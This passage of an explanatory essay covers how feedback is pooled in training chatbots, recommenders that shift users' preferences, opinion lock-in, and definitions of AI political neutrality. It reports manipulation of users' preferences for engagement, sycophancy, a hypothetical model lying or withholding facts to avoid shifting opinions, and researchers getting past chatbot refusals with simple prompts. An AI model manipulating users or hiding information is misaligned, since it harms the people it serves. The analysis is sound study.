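Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the pooled scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule. In their version, an answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

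The majority's favourite can lose under this rule. Suppose the developers add summary C, a badly organised version of B. The 60% rank the summaries A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A. Summary A gets 60% of the vote against each rival, so its average is 60%. Summary B gets 40% against A but 100% against C, so its average is 70%, the highest of the three. Adding C has changed the winner from A to B, even though a majority still prefers A to either of the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that would beat every other one head-to-head. Whoever decides which drafts the raters see can therefore affect the result without meaning to.

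Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 40% really ranked C last, A would win with an average of 80% to B's 70%. But by pretending to prefer C to A, they could make B win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooling preferences this way gives raters an incentive to misreport them.

Pairwise choices also don't show how much people care. In an example from the same paper, a chatbot helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of satisfaction from a mention of the grants, and the other 20% gain 20 points because they learn how to afford college. Mentioning the grants raises average satisfaction by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, but 80% of users would choose an answer that leaves them out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove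 that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover the average. They show that combining different raters' comparisons does work when the hidden differences between raters affect all answers in the same random way. They also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous, because it would favour people with the most extreme preferences.

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should treat the pooling of feedback as a choice among voting rules, and make that choice deliberately. In one of their examples, 23 voters rank three options:

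| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The usual Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Because these results form a cycle, the rule ignores the narrowest win, A's over B, and B comes first. The same votes therefore produce a different winner under each rule.

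Measuring the voters' preferences further would not show which rule to use. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless it lets one voter decide everything. One condition is that the ranking of A against B should depend only on how people rank those two. The Borda count broke this condition when summary C changed the winner. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing which condition to give up. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, describes circumstances in which methods for training on human feedback provably violate similar conditions.

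Developers can account for disagreement among raters instead of choosing a single answer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could vary its answers to a controversial question, since any one answer will leave out some relevant considerations, or give a short list of answers that together represent the raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, so developers can see where raters disagree. They tested it on a public dataset that mixes ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Using a score from near the bottom of each answer's range reduced this to 13%, and the model scored helpfulness almost as accurately as before.

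That caution makes sense for instructions on building a weapon, but on immigration it would almost give a veto to whoever liked an answer least, and most informative answers will annoy somebody. People can still make all these decisions, as the authority version of the confinement claim requires, but those people are normally the developers, and the raters may not know that their ratings are treated as votes.

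### A system that changes what it serves

In the discussion so far, raters' preferences stayed the same while developers counted them in different ways. But a system can also change what the people it serves want, which is called a preference shift. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies how this could happen with recommenders, the programs that choose posts, videos or products for users. Companies increasingly train recommenders to maximise engagement over many visits, not just the next click. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, because more content exists for them or because people with strong tastes engage more. Training for long-term engagement can therefore reward a recommender for moving users towards those tastes, even if nobody at the company wants that.

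The researchers compared several recommenders on simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they saw. The table shows how much value the users got from their choices, judged first by their preferences at the time and then by their initial preferences.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
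| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender shifted users towards a narrow set of preferences. It achieved the most engagement, but users got nothing from it when judged by their original preferences. The penalty made the recommender take account of users' original preferences and how those preferences would have developed if users had seen random content. This reduced engagement by about 30%.

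The simulation shows that a recommender can learn to act on the incentive, but not that real recommenders do. Carroll and colleagues designed simulated users who were more predictable when they had certain preferences, and chose a set-up in which the recommender would learn to exploit this. They say nobody has yet measured how much such unwanted influence occurs in practice. Even if it is common, changing someone's taste in videos is not the same as changing their moral views, though the researchers ask what would follow if the preferences were political.

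### Two days of news

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general mathematical treatment of the problem. They represent a person's state of mind by *θ*, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. *R* is how good she considers the system's action *a* in that state. In simplified form, the system's total score over several steps is

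*R*(*a*₁; *θ*) + *R*(*a*₂; *θ*) + …

If the system's actions can change *θ*, this total is undefined until someone decides which *θ* to use at each step.

Suppose a news app sends Nadia one briefing on immigration a day for two days. Each briefing can be calm or alarming, and every statement in both kinds is true. At first, she would give a calm briefing 5 points and an alarming one 2. But reading an alarming briefing changes her preferences, and from the next day on she gives alarming briefings 10 points and calm ones 1. If she receives only calm briefings, her preferences don't change.

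| Who does the scoring | Calm on both days | Alarming on both days |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia as she was at the start | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Nadia as she is on each day | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| Nadia as she is at the end | 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

An app that learns from a reader's daily ratings of its news briefings will earn a higher total score by alarming her. By the second day she wants alarming news and gets it, so the satisfaction she reports is honest and accurate. The advantage grows with time, and after 30 days alarming briefings would have earned 292 points, compared with 150 for calm ones. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of such cases, a system that looks far enough ahead will change someone's preferences if the new ones would give it a higher average score in the long run.

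An app that considered only today's rating would send the calm briefing, which rates 5 today against 2 for the alternative. But planning less far ahead doesn't always help. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but leaves users disillusioned and less satisfied later. A short-sighted system will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

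### Which self should do the scoring?

Scoring by the later self has the most obvious drawback, because an app can then do anything to Nadia as long as she approves afterwards. Carroll and colleagues suggest that chatbots are usually trained in a similar way, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. They see this as one explanation for sycophancy.

Scoring by the earlier self would protect Nadia from the alarming briefings, but it would also hold her to views she might have good reason to abandon. If she had already been frightened of immigrants when she first used the app, it would keep sending her alarming news even if she later calmed down. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that has learned the preferences of a man who endorses his own unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot would encourage this thinking even if he was about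 to question it.

A person can also want something that they will later hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but living as a poet would make him dislike being one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

A third possibility is to score by an idealised self, such as Nadia as she would be if she knew all the facts and had thought carefully. This works well for preferences that rest on factual mistakes. If she fears immigration only because she overestimates crime, her better-informed self would not fear it, and the app could work this out by factual means. But Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that people's values can change without their becoming better informed. If Nadia knows the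 same facts before and after the alarming briefings but now cares more about order, the designer cannot tell from the facts which Nadia is the ideal one and would have to choose. An app that serves the self the designer chose may overrule the actual Nadia.

Another rule would let the app influence Nadia only when every version of her would prefer the result to having no app. Carroll and colleagues call a policy that meets this condition unambiguously desirable. Suppose that without the app she would read a calm newspaper, which she would rate the same as the calm briefings. The original Nadia scores any plan that includes an alarming briefing below the newspaper, so the app could never send her one. That seems right here, but the rule would often stop a system from doing anything, even things most people would welcome.

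The reason is that the same numbers can fit a different story. A music app can play Nadia pop songs, which she gives 5 points, or string quartets, which she gives 2. After hearing a quartet, she learns to love them and then gives quartets 10 points and pop songs 1. Many people would call this an education. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story with identical mathematics can make the influence in their own examples look desirable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying people's expressed preferences doesn't show whether a system respects their agency or gets compliance "by shaping what humans come to want". Somebody has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate, and a record of what Nadia wanted each day doesn't contain that judgement.

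### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also have a more basic objection to using preferences as the measure of value. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a preference results from judgement rather than being its foundation. A rater's preference for summary A shows only that she ranked it higher. She may have found it fairer, clearer or more flattering to her side, and each reason would lead her to look for something different in the next answer.

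People can't always rank their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find that neither option is better, without finding them equally good. If they were equal, a small improvement to either, such as an extra £100, would decide the matter, but here it would not. A survey that makes her choose will still record a preference, and a Bradley–Terry model will turn it into a score that implies a trade-off between freedom and security she never made.

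Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that scores work well enough in narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people are usually willing to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort. This gives some support to the claim that AI can be confined to factual work, since it suggests that an AI can serve people's preferences in limited technical tasks without settling deeper questions about what they value.

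For general assistants, they propose standards that suit the system's role and that everyone affected has a say in. A standard for news services might forbid them to frighten readers in order to keep them, which would rule out Nadia's alarming briefings however highly she rated them. It would also protect others from a user with harmful preferences. But agreeing on such a standard means making a value judgement, and people who disagree about immigration may disagree about the standard too. Under this proposal, measuring preferences does not replace that argument. People still have to conduct it, as the authority version of the confinement claim requires.

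### Models that learn from people who have learned from models

Preference shifts can also build up across a population. A company that retrains its chatbot on new text and new ratings will collect some opinions that its earlier chatbot helped to form. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that this loop could entrench existing views. They use "lock-in" for a state in which some ideas or values dominate and persist while alternatives dwindle.

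In one mathematical model, an AI and a group of users try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user keeps making her own imperfect measurements. The AI combines the users' beliefs and reports the result, which each user then combines with her own evidence. Every user treats the AI as an independent source, so when her own opinion comes back to her through the AI, she counts it a second time.

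Let *λ*₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's belief and *λ*₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. If the AI's confidence rises by one unit, each of *n* users becomes more confident by *λ*₂, and each passes back *λ*₁ times that amount. After one round trip, the AI's original unit has become

*n* × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂.

If this is less than 1, the echo dies away and the group finds the truth. If it is more than 1, the echo grows with every round until new measurements hardly count, and the group becomes certain of a false answer. With 100 users, each unit comes back as 0.25 if both weights are 0.05, and as 4 if both are 0.2.

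The threshold looks very easy to cross with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. Fact-checking also works against lock-in, as do AI abilities that don't come from imitating people. Giving everyone a personal chatbot would break the large loop into many small ones. A loop with one user crosses the threshold only if *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ exceeds 1, so at least one side has to trust the other more than itself.

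The model applies to a factual question with a true answer. If the question were whether landlords ought to accept refugees, users would have no measurements to correct them when their own views were echoed back. The group might then converge even more easily, but nobody could show that it was wrong, as they could on a question about wages or crime.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 agents, each played by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents held opinions on one of four contested topics from a Reddit debating forum, including population decline and American campaign finance. In each round they consulted an "authority" that they believed was an expert, but it compiled its view from theirs. On all four topics, opinion converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In one run, the agents began in two camps with an average of about 0.5 and ended almost unanimous at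 around 0.9.

This result supports the mechanism but is weak evidence about people. All the agents were copies of the same model, so shared tendencies may have made their views converge. They were also told how much to trust the authority and were given no new evidence. People argue with friends, read other sources and sometimes enjoy disagreeing.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about people in WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 users had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on ideas related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, this variety declined among people using GPT-4 but increased among those using GPT-3.5.

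The researchers then looked at the dates when a new version of the model replaced an old one. If newer versions passed users' own ideas back to them, variety might start to fall faster at those points. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates they could test. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, they found a decline on all six measures, but only two were statistically clear.

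Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might, for instance, be better at certain jobs and so attract a narrower range of requests. The messages are also an indirect sign of what people value, because someone can ask a chatbot about fewer moral topics without changing any moral view. In the British experiments, the influence of a single political conversation mostly faded within months, which suggests that a loop would need frequent use to sustain it. Qiu and colleagues propose randomised experiments, such as a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for only some users.

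### A machine for finding common ground

Modelling preferences can also help people who disagree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a social or political question, and the machine drafts a statement that the group might endorse.

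A language model first writes several candidate statements. A reward model then predicts how each member would rank them, based on the opinion that member wrote. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and selects a statement. The members criticise it, and the machine revises it in response. Because the reward model predicts each member's ranking separately, it avoids averaging everybody into one imaginary rater.

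Across the experiments, which had 5,734 participants in total, people preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Tessler and colleagues also report that the statements included dissenting views prominently instead of simply reflecting the majority's. Groups were less divided after using the machine, but not after sharing opinions without it.

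Participants often changed their views during the process, so the AI did influence political opinion, though in a way many people would welcome. A good statement may have changed their minds by showing them that they agreed more than they had realised, or by helping them understand an objection. They may also have moved towards the statement because it was presented as the group's view, like the residents in the earlier example who adopted whatever norm the newspaper reported as popular.

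Tessler and colleagues designed the machine to maximise the group's approval of the statement. Approval can rise because the statement fits the members' opinions better or because their opinions have moved to fit the statement, and it is hard to tell which has happened. Nadia's ratings have the same ambiguity. A human mediator is also tempted to win approval by changing members' opinions, though on a smaller scale.

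The researchers also chose the voting rule for the participants. The Schulze method, like ranked pairs, compares options head to head. In the example with 23 voters, it would pick B, while the Borda count picks C. The rule may make no difference in a group that largely agrees, but in a divided group it can determine which compromise the members see and therefore which one they can converge on.

Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* considers the findings statistically sound, but argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. Neighbours who settle a dispute over refugee housing face to face may learn to trust one another, which a well-drafted statement can't achieve by itself. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that relatively little empirical work has tested how well AI tools support deliberation.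 A useful next experiment would give similar groups the same opinions but select their statements by different voting rules. If the groups ended up with different views, the choice of rule would have influenced members' judgement as well as the wording of their agreement.

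## Can design or law keep AI neutral on contested questions?

Developers who want a chatbot to be neutral have to decide what counts as fair to people who disagree, as does anyone choosing a voting rule for a machine that drafts compromises, because neutrality has several meanings. Suppose a woman whose country is about to hold a referendum on abortion asks a chatbot whether abortion should be legal. Depending on which meaning its developers chose, the chatbot might refuse to answer, try not to change her mind, state only true facts, present both sides, or give a reply that both sides consider fair.

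### Refusing to answer

Refusing to answer political questions only works if the chatbot can tell which questions are political. How early in pregnancy a baby can survive outside the womb is a medical question, but the answer may affect how someone votes in an abortion referendum. If the chatbot refuses to answer, the voter will rely on what they already believe or ask a less careful source. Refusals can also favour one side, as when a chatbot writes a speech for one campaign but declines to write one for the other.

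A narrower policy is to let AI discuss a contested question but not recommend an answer. NPR reports that when Adam Johnson, the voter in West Virginia, asked ChatGPT about his ballot, it replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. This serves the authority version of the confinement claim, since Johnson makes the decision. It does little for the influence version, because the comparison can still affect his choice.

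### Having no effect on opinion

Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) that developers should not train an AI to leave people's opinions unchanged. He accepts that they could do so by measuring how far conversations with a model shifted people's voting intentions, then adjusting the model and repeating the experiment until the shift disappeared. But this training would penalise every change of mind, including well-reasoned ones. The model might argue with users, hide important information or lie to them to keep their opinions the same.

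For example, the woman may support a ban on abortion after 15 weeks because she believes that babies born at that stage can survive, when in fact none do. If the chatbot tells her this when she asks, she may change her vote, and the training would have penalised that answer. The chatbot would score better by avoiding the question, or by telling her the truth and then adding an argument for the ban to cancel its effect. Stray compares this to a known problem in robotics, where a robot penalised for any change to its surroundings has a reason to stop people from changing them too.

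The strength of this argument depends on what the developers measure. If they measured only average opinion, a chatbot could pass without lying, because shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. They could instead compare each group of users with similar people who had not used the chatbot. The chatbot would then not need to counteract what users learn from friends and newspapers to pass, but withholding persuasive facts would still help it do so.

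People may also welcome AI's influence. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide that used data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site, during the 2024 elections. In an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, people who used the guide rated it as accurate and unbiased. They also became more likely to say they would vote, felt less hostility towards the other party and chose candidates who better matched their policy preferences. Voter guides are meant to help people choose, so a definition of neutrality that required having no effect would count this guide as a failure.

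### Saying only true things

A chatbot that follows a truth-only rule could still campaign by choosing which facts to present, as in the work permits example. It could tell the woman that a legal abortion in the United States is less likely to kill her than giving birth, or that an ultrasound can usually detect cardiac activity about six weeks into a pregnancy. Stray observes that even the most biased media rarely lie outright, because there are so many ways to slant true facts.

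Even on practical questions, accurate answers can leave out what people need. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested chatbots' answers to voters before the 2026 midterms and classed 16% of them as accurate but missing important information, such as a deadline or an accepted way to prove identity. The testers could spot these gaps because election law sets out the deadlines, but there is no comparable standard for which facts about abortion a voter ought to hear.

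Training a model to be truthful may also give it a political lean. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Suyash Fulay and colleagues trained reward models on true and false statements, then used them to score pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topic. The left-leaning statements tended to score higher. This lean was strongest on subjects such as climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

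One explanation is that the facts support left-wing views on some subjects, and another is that the people who compiled the collections favoured the left. Neither fully explains why training on facts would raise the score of a statement about what the government ought to do, since facts alone can't make such a statement true or false.

Other work suggests that post-training in general adds to the lean. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) found that all 18 language models they tested preferred the Democratic presidential nominee. The preference was stronger in models trained to follow instructions than in the text predictors they came from. But that training rewards much more than truthfulness, so the result doesn't show which part of it strengthened the preference.

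### Presenting both sides

A chatbot that presented both sides would give the woman the argument that she has a right to decide what happens to her body and the argument that a fetus has a right to life. Some chatbots already do roughly this. According to Digital Trends, the Washington Post found that Google's Gemini gave both left- and right-leaning arguments in more than 90% of its answers to a set of political questions, while OpenAI's model gave one-sided, left-leaning answers 80% of the time.

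This policy works badly on questions of fact. If the woman asks whether abortion causes breast cancer, giving each answer equal space would mislead her, because large studies have found no link. So the chatbot has to sort factual questions from value questions before applying the policy. Equal space doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, since a chatbot could give one side a moving story and the other an abstract principle of the same length.

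### Equal approval from each side

Stray proposes letting the opposing sides judge whether an answer is fair. Researchers would show a reply to people on each side and ask whether it fairly represents their view, among others, not whether they agree with it or would have written it that way. The chatbot should then give the answer with the highest approval rate among those that all sides approve at the same rate. Stray calls this maximum equal approval and bases it on Wikipedia's policy that all the major participants in a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately.

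The table shows invented survey results for five replies to the question about abortion.

| Reply | Approval among supporters of legal abortion | Approval among opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Argues mainly for a woman's right to choose | 85% | 20% |
| Argues mainly for a fetus's right to life | 15% | 80% |
| Notes briefly that people disagree | 30% | 30% |
| Gives the strongest case for each side | 55% | 55% |
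| Gives both cases and more medical detail | 70% | 60% |

Two replies win equal approval from both sides, and the one that gives the strongest case for each side has the higher approval of the two. The reply with more medical detail is more popular with both sides, but a strict requirement of equal percentages would rule it out. Stray also describes the target as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously. By that definition the more detailed reply would win, because at least 60% of each side approve of it. A developer would have to decide whether the 10-point gap between the sides matters more than the extra approval.

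The measure has advantages over the other definitions. It detects slanted selection, since people usually notice when somebody has left out their best argument. It also favours accurate replies if both sides care about accuracy. And it allows people to change their minds. The woman may read the strongest case for each side and switch her vote, and Stray doesn't consider this a failure as long as both sides think the presentation is fair. He therefore gives up the influence version and instead sets a condition on how AI may influence people.

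On the most divisive topics, few people may approve of any reply. Research on the hostile media effect shows that partisans tend to see even careful, balanced reporting as biased against them. Stray suggests that the best available answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win only 20% approval from each side, in which case four in five people would consider the officially neutral answer unfair. A group could also gain by withholding approval. If opponents of abortion refused to approve any reply that presented the other side well, an AI designed to seek equal approval would move towards replies that favoured them.

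### Who counts as a side?

Many people would allow abortion early in pregnancy and forbid it later. Suppose only 25% of them approve of the reply that makes the strongest case for each side, because it leaves out their view, while a reply that adds their view wins 45% approval from each of the three groups. If researchers recognise only two sides, the chatbot will give the first reply, which has 55% approval from both, but if they recognise three, it will give the second. The chatbot's reply can therefore change with the number of sides researchers recognise, even if nobody's opinion about abortion or the replies changes.

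Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and he thinks it may be practical to survey as few as three to five groups. That is too few to represent every party in some democracies. Miyazaki and Hall's study of the voting advice that AI models gave in Japan used a ballot with eleven parties, from the Communists to the far-right Sanseito. Surveyors limited to five groups would have to merge or drop some of these parties, and each party's supporters would object to different mergers.

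Stray's measure gives every recognised group equal weight, however small. This protects minorities, but it also gives groups a reason to seek recognition. Stray warns that an adversary could plant material in a model's training data to make a position look more popular than it is. Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* adds that people with better access to developers could have more influence over what the system treats as neutral.

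Stray would also let the sides an answer presents depend on the user. Most people who ask about the shape of the Earth don't need the case for a flat one, but he would include it for a user who believes the Earth is flat, partly out of respect. Two people could then get different answers to the same question, much as the Princeton audit found with ChatGPT's memory.

Abortion raises a further difficulty, because surveying more people would not settle who is right. Opponents may object that the fetus has the most at stake and can't answer a survey. Supporters may reply that this assumes the fetus is someone whose approval matters, which is what the two sides disagree about.

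### Neutral to a degree

The best-known academic case against perfect neutrality is *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025), by Jillian Fisher and colleagues. They argue that people disagree about what is neutral, and that training data, design choices and users' behaviour introduce bias. But they borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight techniques for getting closer to it. Some, such as refusing, presenting a range of reasonable views or disclosing a bias, apply to single answers. Others apply to a whole system, or to the market, where different models could offer different outlooks.

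This is a sensible reply to anyone who thinks developers needn't try because they can't fully succeed. A chatbot that gives both cases on abortion and states that it relied mostly on American sources is better than one that campaigns for one side. But developers still need a definition of neutrality to tell which of two imperfect chatbots is closer to it. For example, the brief reply in the table probably influences people less than the detailed one, but the detailed one represents them better.

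Relying on a variety of models has its own drawbacks. Stray thinks it would direct people to chatbots that share their views. It also wouldn't help the designers of any one chatbot decide how to handle questions they had not foreseen.

### Developers' rules

OpenAI sets out its rules for political topics in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) summarises the aim as keeping ChatGPT objective by default while leaving the user in control.

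Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) states that Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and should be able to describe each side's views in words that side would accept. It should also offer several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus. In training, Anthropic names abortion among the topics on which Claude should inform users without taking sides. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a similar statement from the company that answers on politics should help users "reach their own conclusions".

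Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, divides questions much as the confinement claim does. Under it, Claude should be reticent mainly where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, as with the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly.

Rules against giving verdicts help keep AI from acting as an authority on contested questions. Anthropic also tries to limit AI's influence on people's views, and has trained Claude not to produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". The word "unduly" allows for some influence, and Anthropic has to decide how much.

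### Developers' tests of their own models

OpenAI's bias test uses about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political positions each. On immigration, a neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while a charged conservative one refers to an invasion and asks why the military isn't making the border safer. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. An answer counts as biased if it dismisses the user's view, amplifies it, presents political opinions as the tested model's own, covers one side selectively or refuses without a valid reason.

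OpenAI's models showed little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, especially those from the left. The worst bias scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than these older models.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show any sign of political bias. The total includes answers about subjects such as recipes and computer code. If one answer in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. The estimate doesn't contradict the Washington Post's 80% figure, because the Post asked only political questions and defined bias differently.

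Anthropic tested six models with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, such as one for each party's approach to health care, and scored whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

A model can score high on this test without balancing each answer. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. For example, a supporter and an opponent of legal abortion could each ask for an essay defending their own side and receive equally good ones. The pair would count as even-handed, but each user might see only their own side's arguments.

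In both tests the company chose the questions, the definition of bias and the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers along with its rivals'. Anthropic checked a sample of these grades against GPT-5's, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement in a similar evaluation with human graders. That shows the grades are consistent, but two models trained on much the same text could miss the same biases.

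Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that, where the graders disagreed, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply merely said the issue was complex, or in which one side got a noticeably more persuasive answer. Claude marked such pairs down. The graders seem to have weighted parts of the definition differently.

The set-up may have favoured Claude. Anthropic ran its own models with the standing instructions they use on its website but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. It says such instructions can noticeably affect the results. Anthropic disclosed these choices and published the questions and grading instructions so that others can repeat the test.

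The companies also have reasons to want good scores. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic published its results while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI". Stray's definition would require asking people on each side of an issue whether the answers represented them, but neither company's scores are based on that.

### When a model has to choose

Anthropic tests how well models help both sides, but a model that does this well may still favour one side when it has to choose. Researchers at Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, had Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol pick a candidate in nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterms. IBTimes UK reports that they asked each model whom to vote for and told it not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". Grok mostly chose Republicans and GPT mostly chose Democrats, and they named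 the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races.

The researchers accessed the models through an application programming interface (API), which developers use to build models into their own products. OpenAI objected that this doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Both ChatGPT and the Grok app initially declined the same request. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get around the refusals and that the apps then made largely the same choices. If he is right, refusing to answer hides a model's preference but doesn't remove it, and the preference could still affect which facts the model looks up, even when a user doesn't ask for a recommendation.

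The two models' preferences seem to have different origins. TechCrunch, a news site, asked Parikh to repeat 30 races with web search turned off. OpenAI's model still chose Democrats in 24, chose a Republican in one and declined to choose in five. Grok declined to choose in 27 and chose Democrats in the other three. Parikh concluded that the preferences of OpenAI's model came mostly from training, while Grok's choices depended on what it searched for and found. Thirty races is a small sample, but the result suggests that OpenAI's own test, which left out web search, could miss preferences that appear only when a model searches the web.

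The sources a model uses may vary with the task. Convovo found that Grok often cited conservative websites and cited X in 41% of its answers. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced the sources five models used when voters asked about Senate races, and reported that Grok drew heavily on the New York Times.

OpenAI's objection is partly fair. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) likewise argues that commercial chatbots differ substantially from the models developers reach through an API, which is why the Princeton team used people's own accounts. But the difference isn't always large. According to NPR, when Anthropic made a similar objection to the test of seven chatbots' election answers, the researchers said they had compared Claude's API with its website and found similar results.

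Anthropic also states that API customers don't have to follow its rules on even-handedness and can configure Claude to reflect their own values. The rules therefore apply mainly to Anthropic's own products. A campaign group could use Claude to build a one-sided abortion adviser, subject to Anthropic's usage policy.

Safeguards can also change without users noticing. Before the midterms, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to the Princeton team's voting-advice questions cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into the product. CITP Blog reports that none of the answers cited it about a week after the election.

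### The US order on federal AI

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars it from manipulating its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

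The order combines the truth-only definition with a ban on deliberate slant. The ban on intentional judgements would not obviously apply if a federal health chatbot steered the woman with true statements because of its training data or an unplanned habit. The order's example of dogma also comes from one side of American politics. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) describes the administration as using executive orders and federal buying power to influence the values in AI systems.

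In October 2025, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that companies did not yet know how to comply. The White House budget office issued guidance that December that relies mostly on disclosure. Vendors must supply documents such as an acceptable use policy and a model description, and give users a way to report bad answers. Agencies can also ask for bias test results, so a company's tests of its own models may become part of the evidence that it has complied.

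The two principles target the influence version, but only within government. They don't reserve any decision for a person, so an agency could follow them and still let a truthful, nonpartisan model decide who receives a benefit. They also don't cover the chatbots most voters use, although a company that trains one model for all its customers may apply the government's preferences to everybody.

### The EU AI Act

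The European Union's 2024 AI Act comes closer to writing the confinement claim into law. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk and requires developers of those systems to manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Article 6(3) exempts an otherwise high-risk system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also do a limited job, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a person's assessment. Systems that profile people can't use the exemption, so COMPAS, which scores individual defendants, would not qualify.

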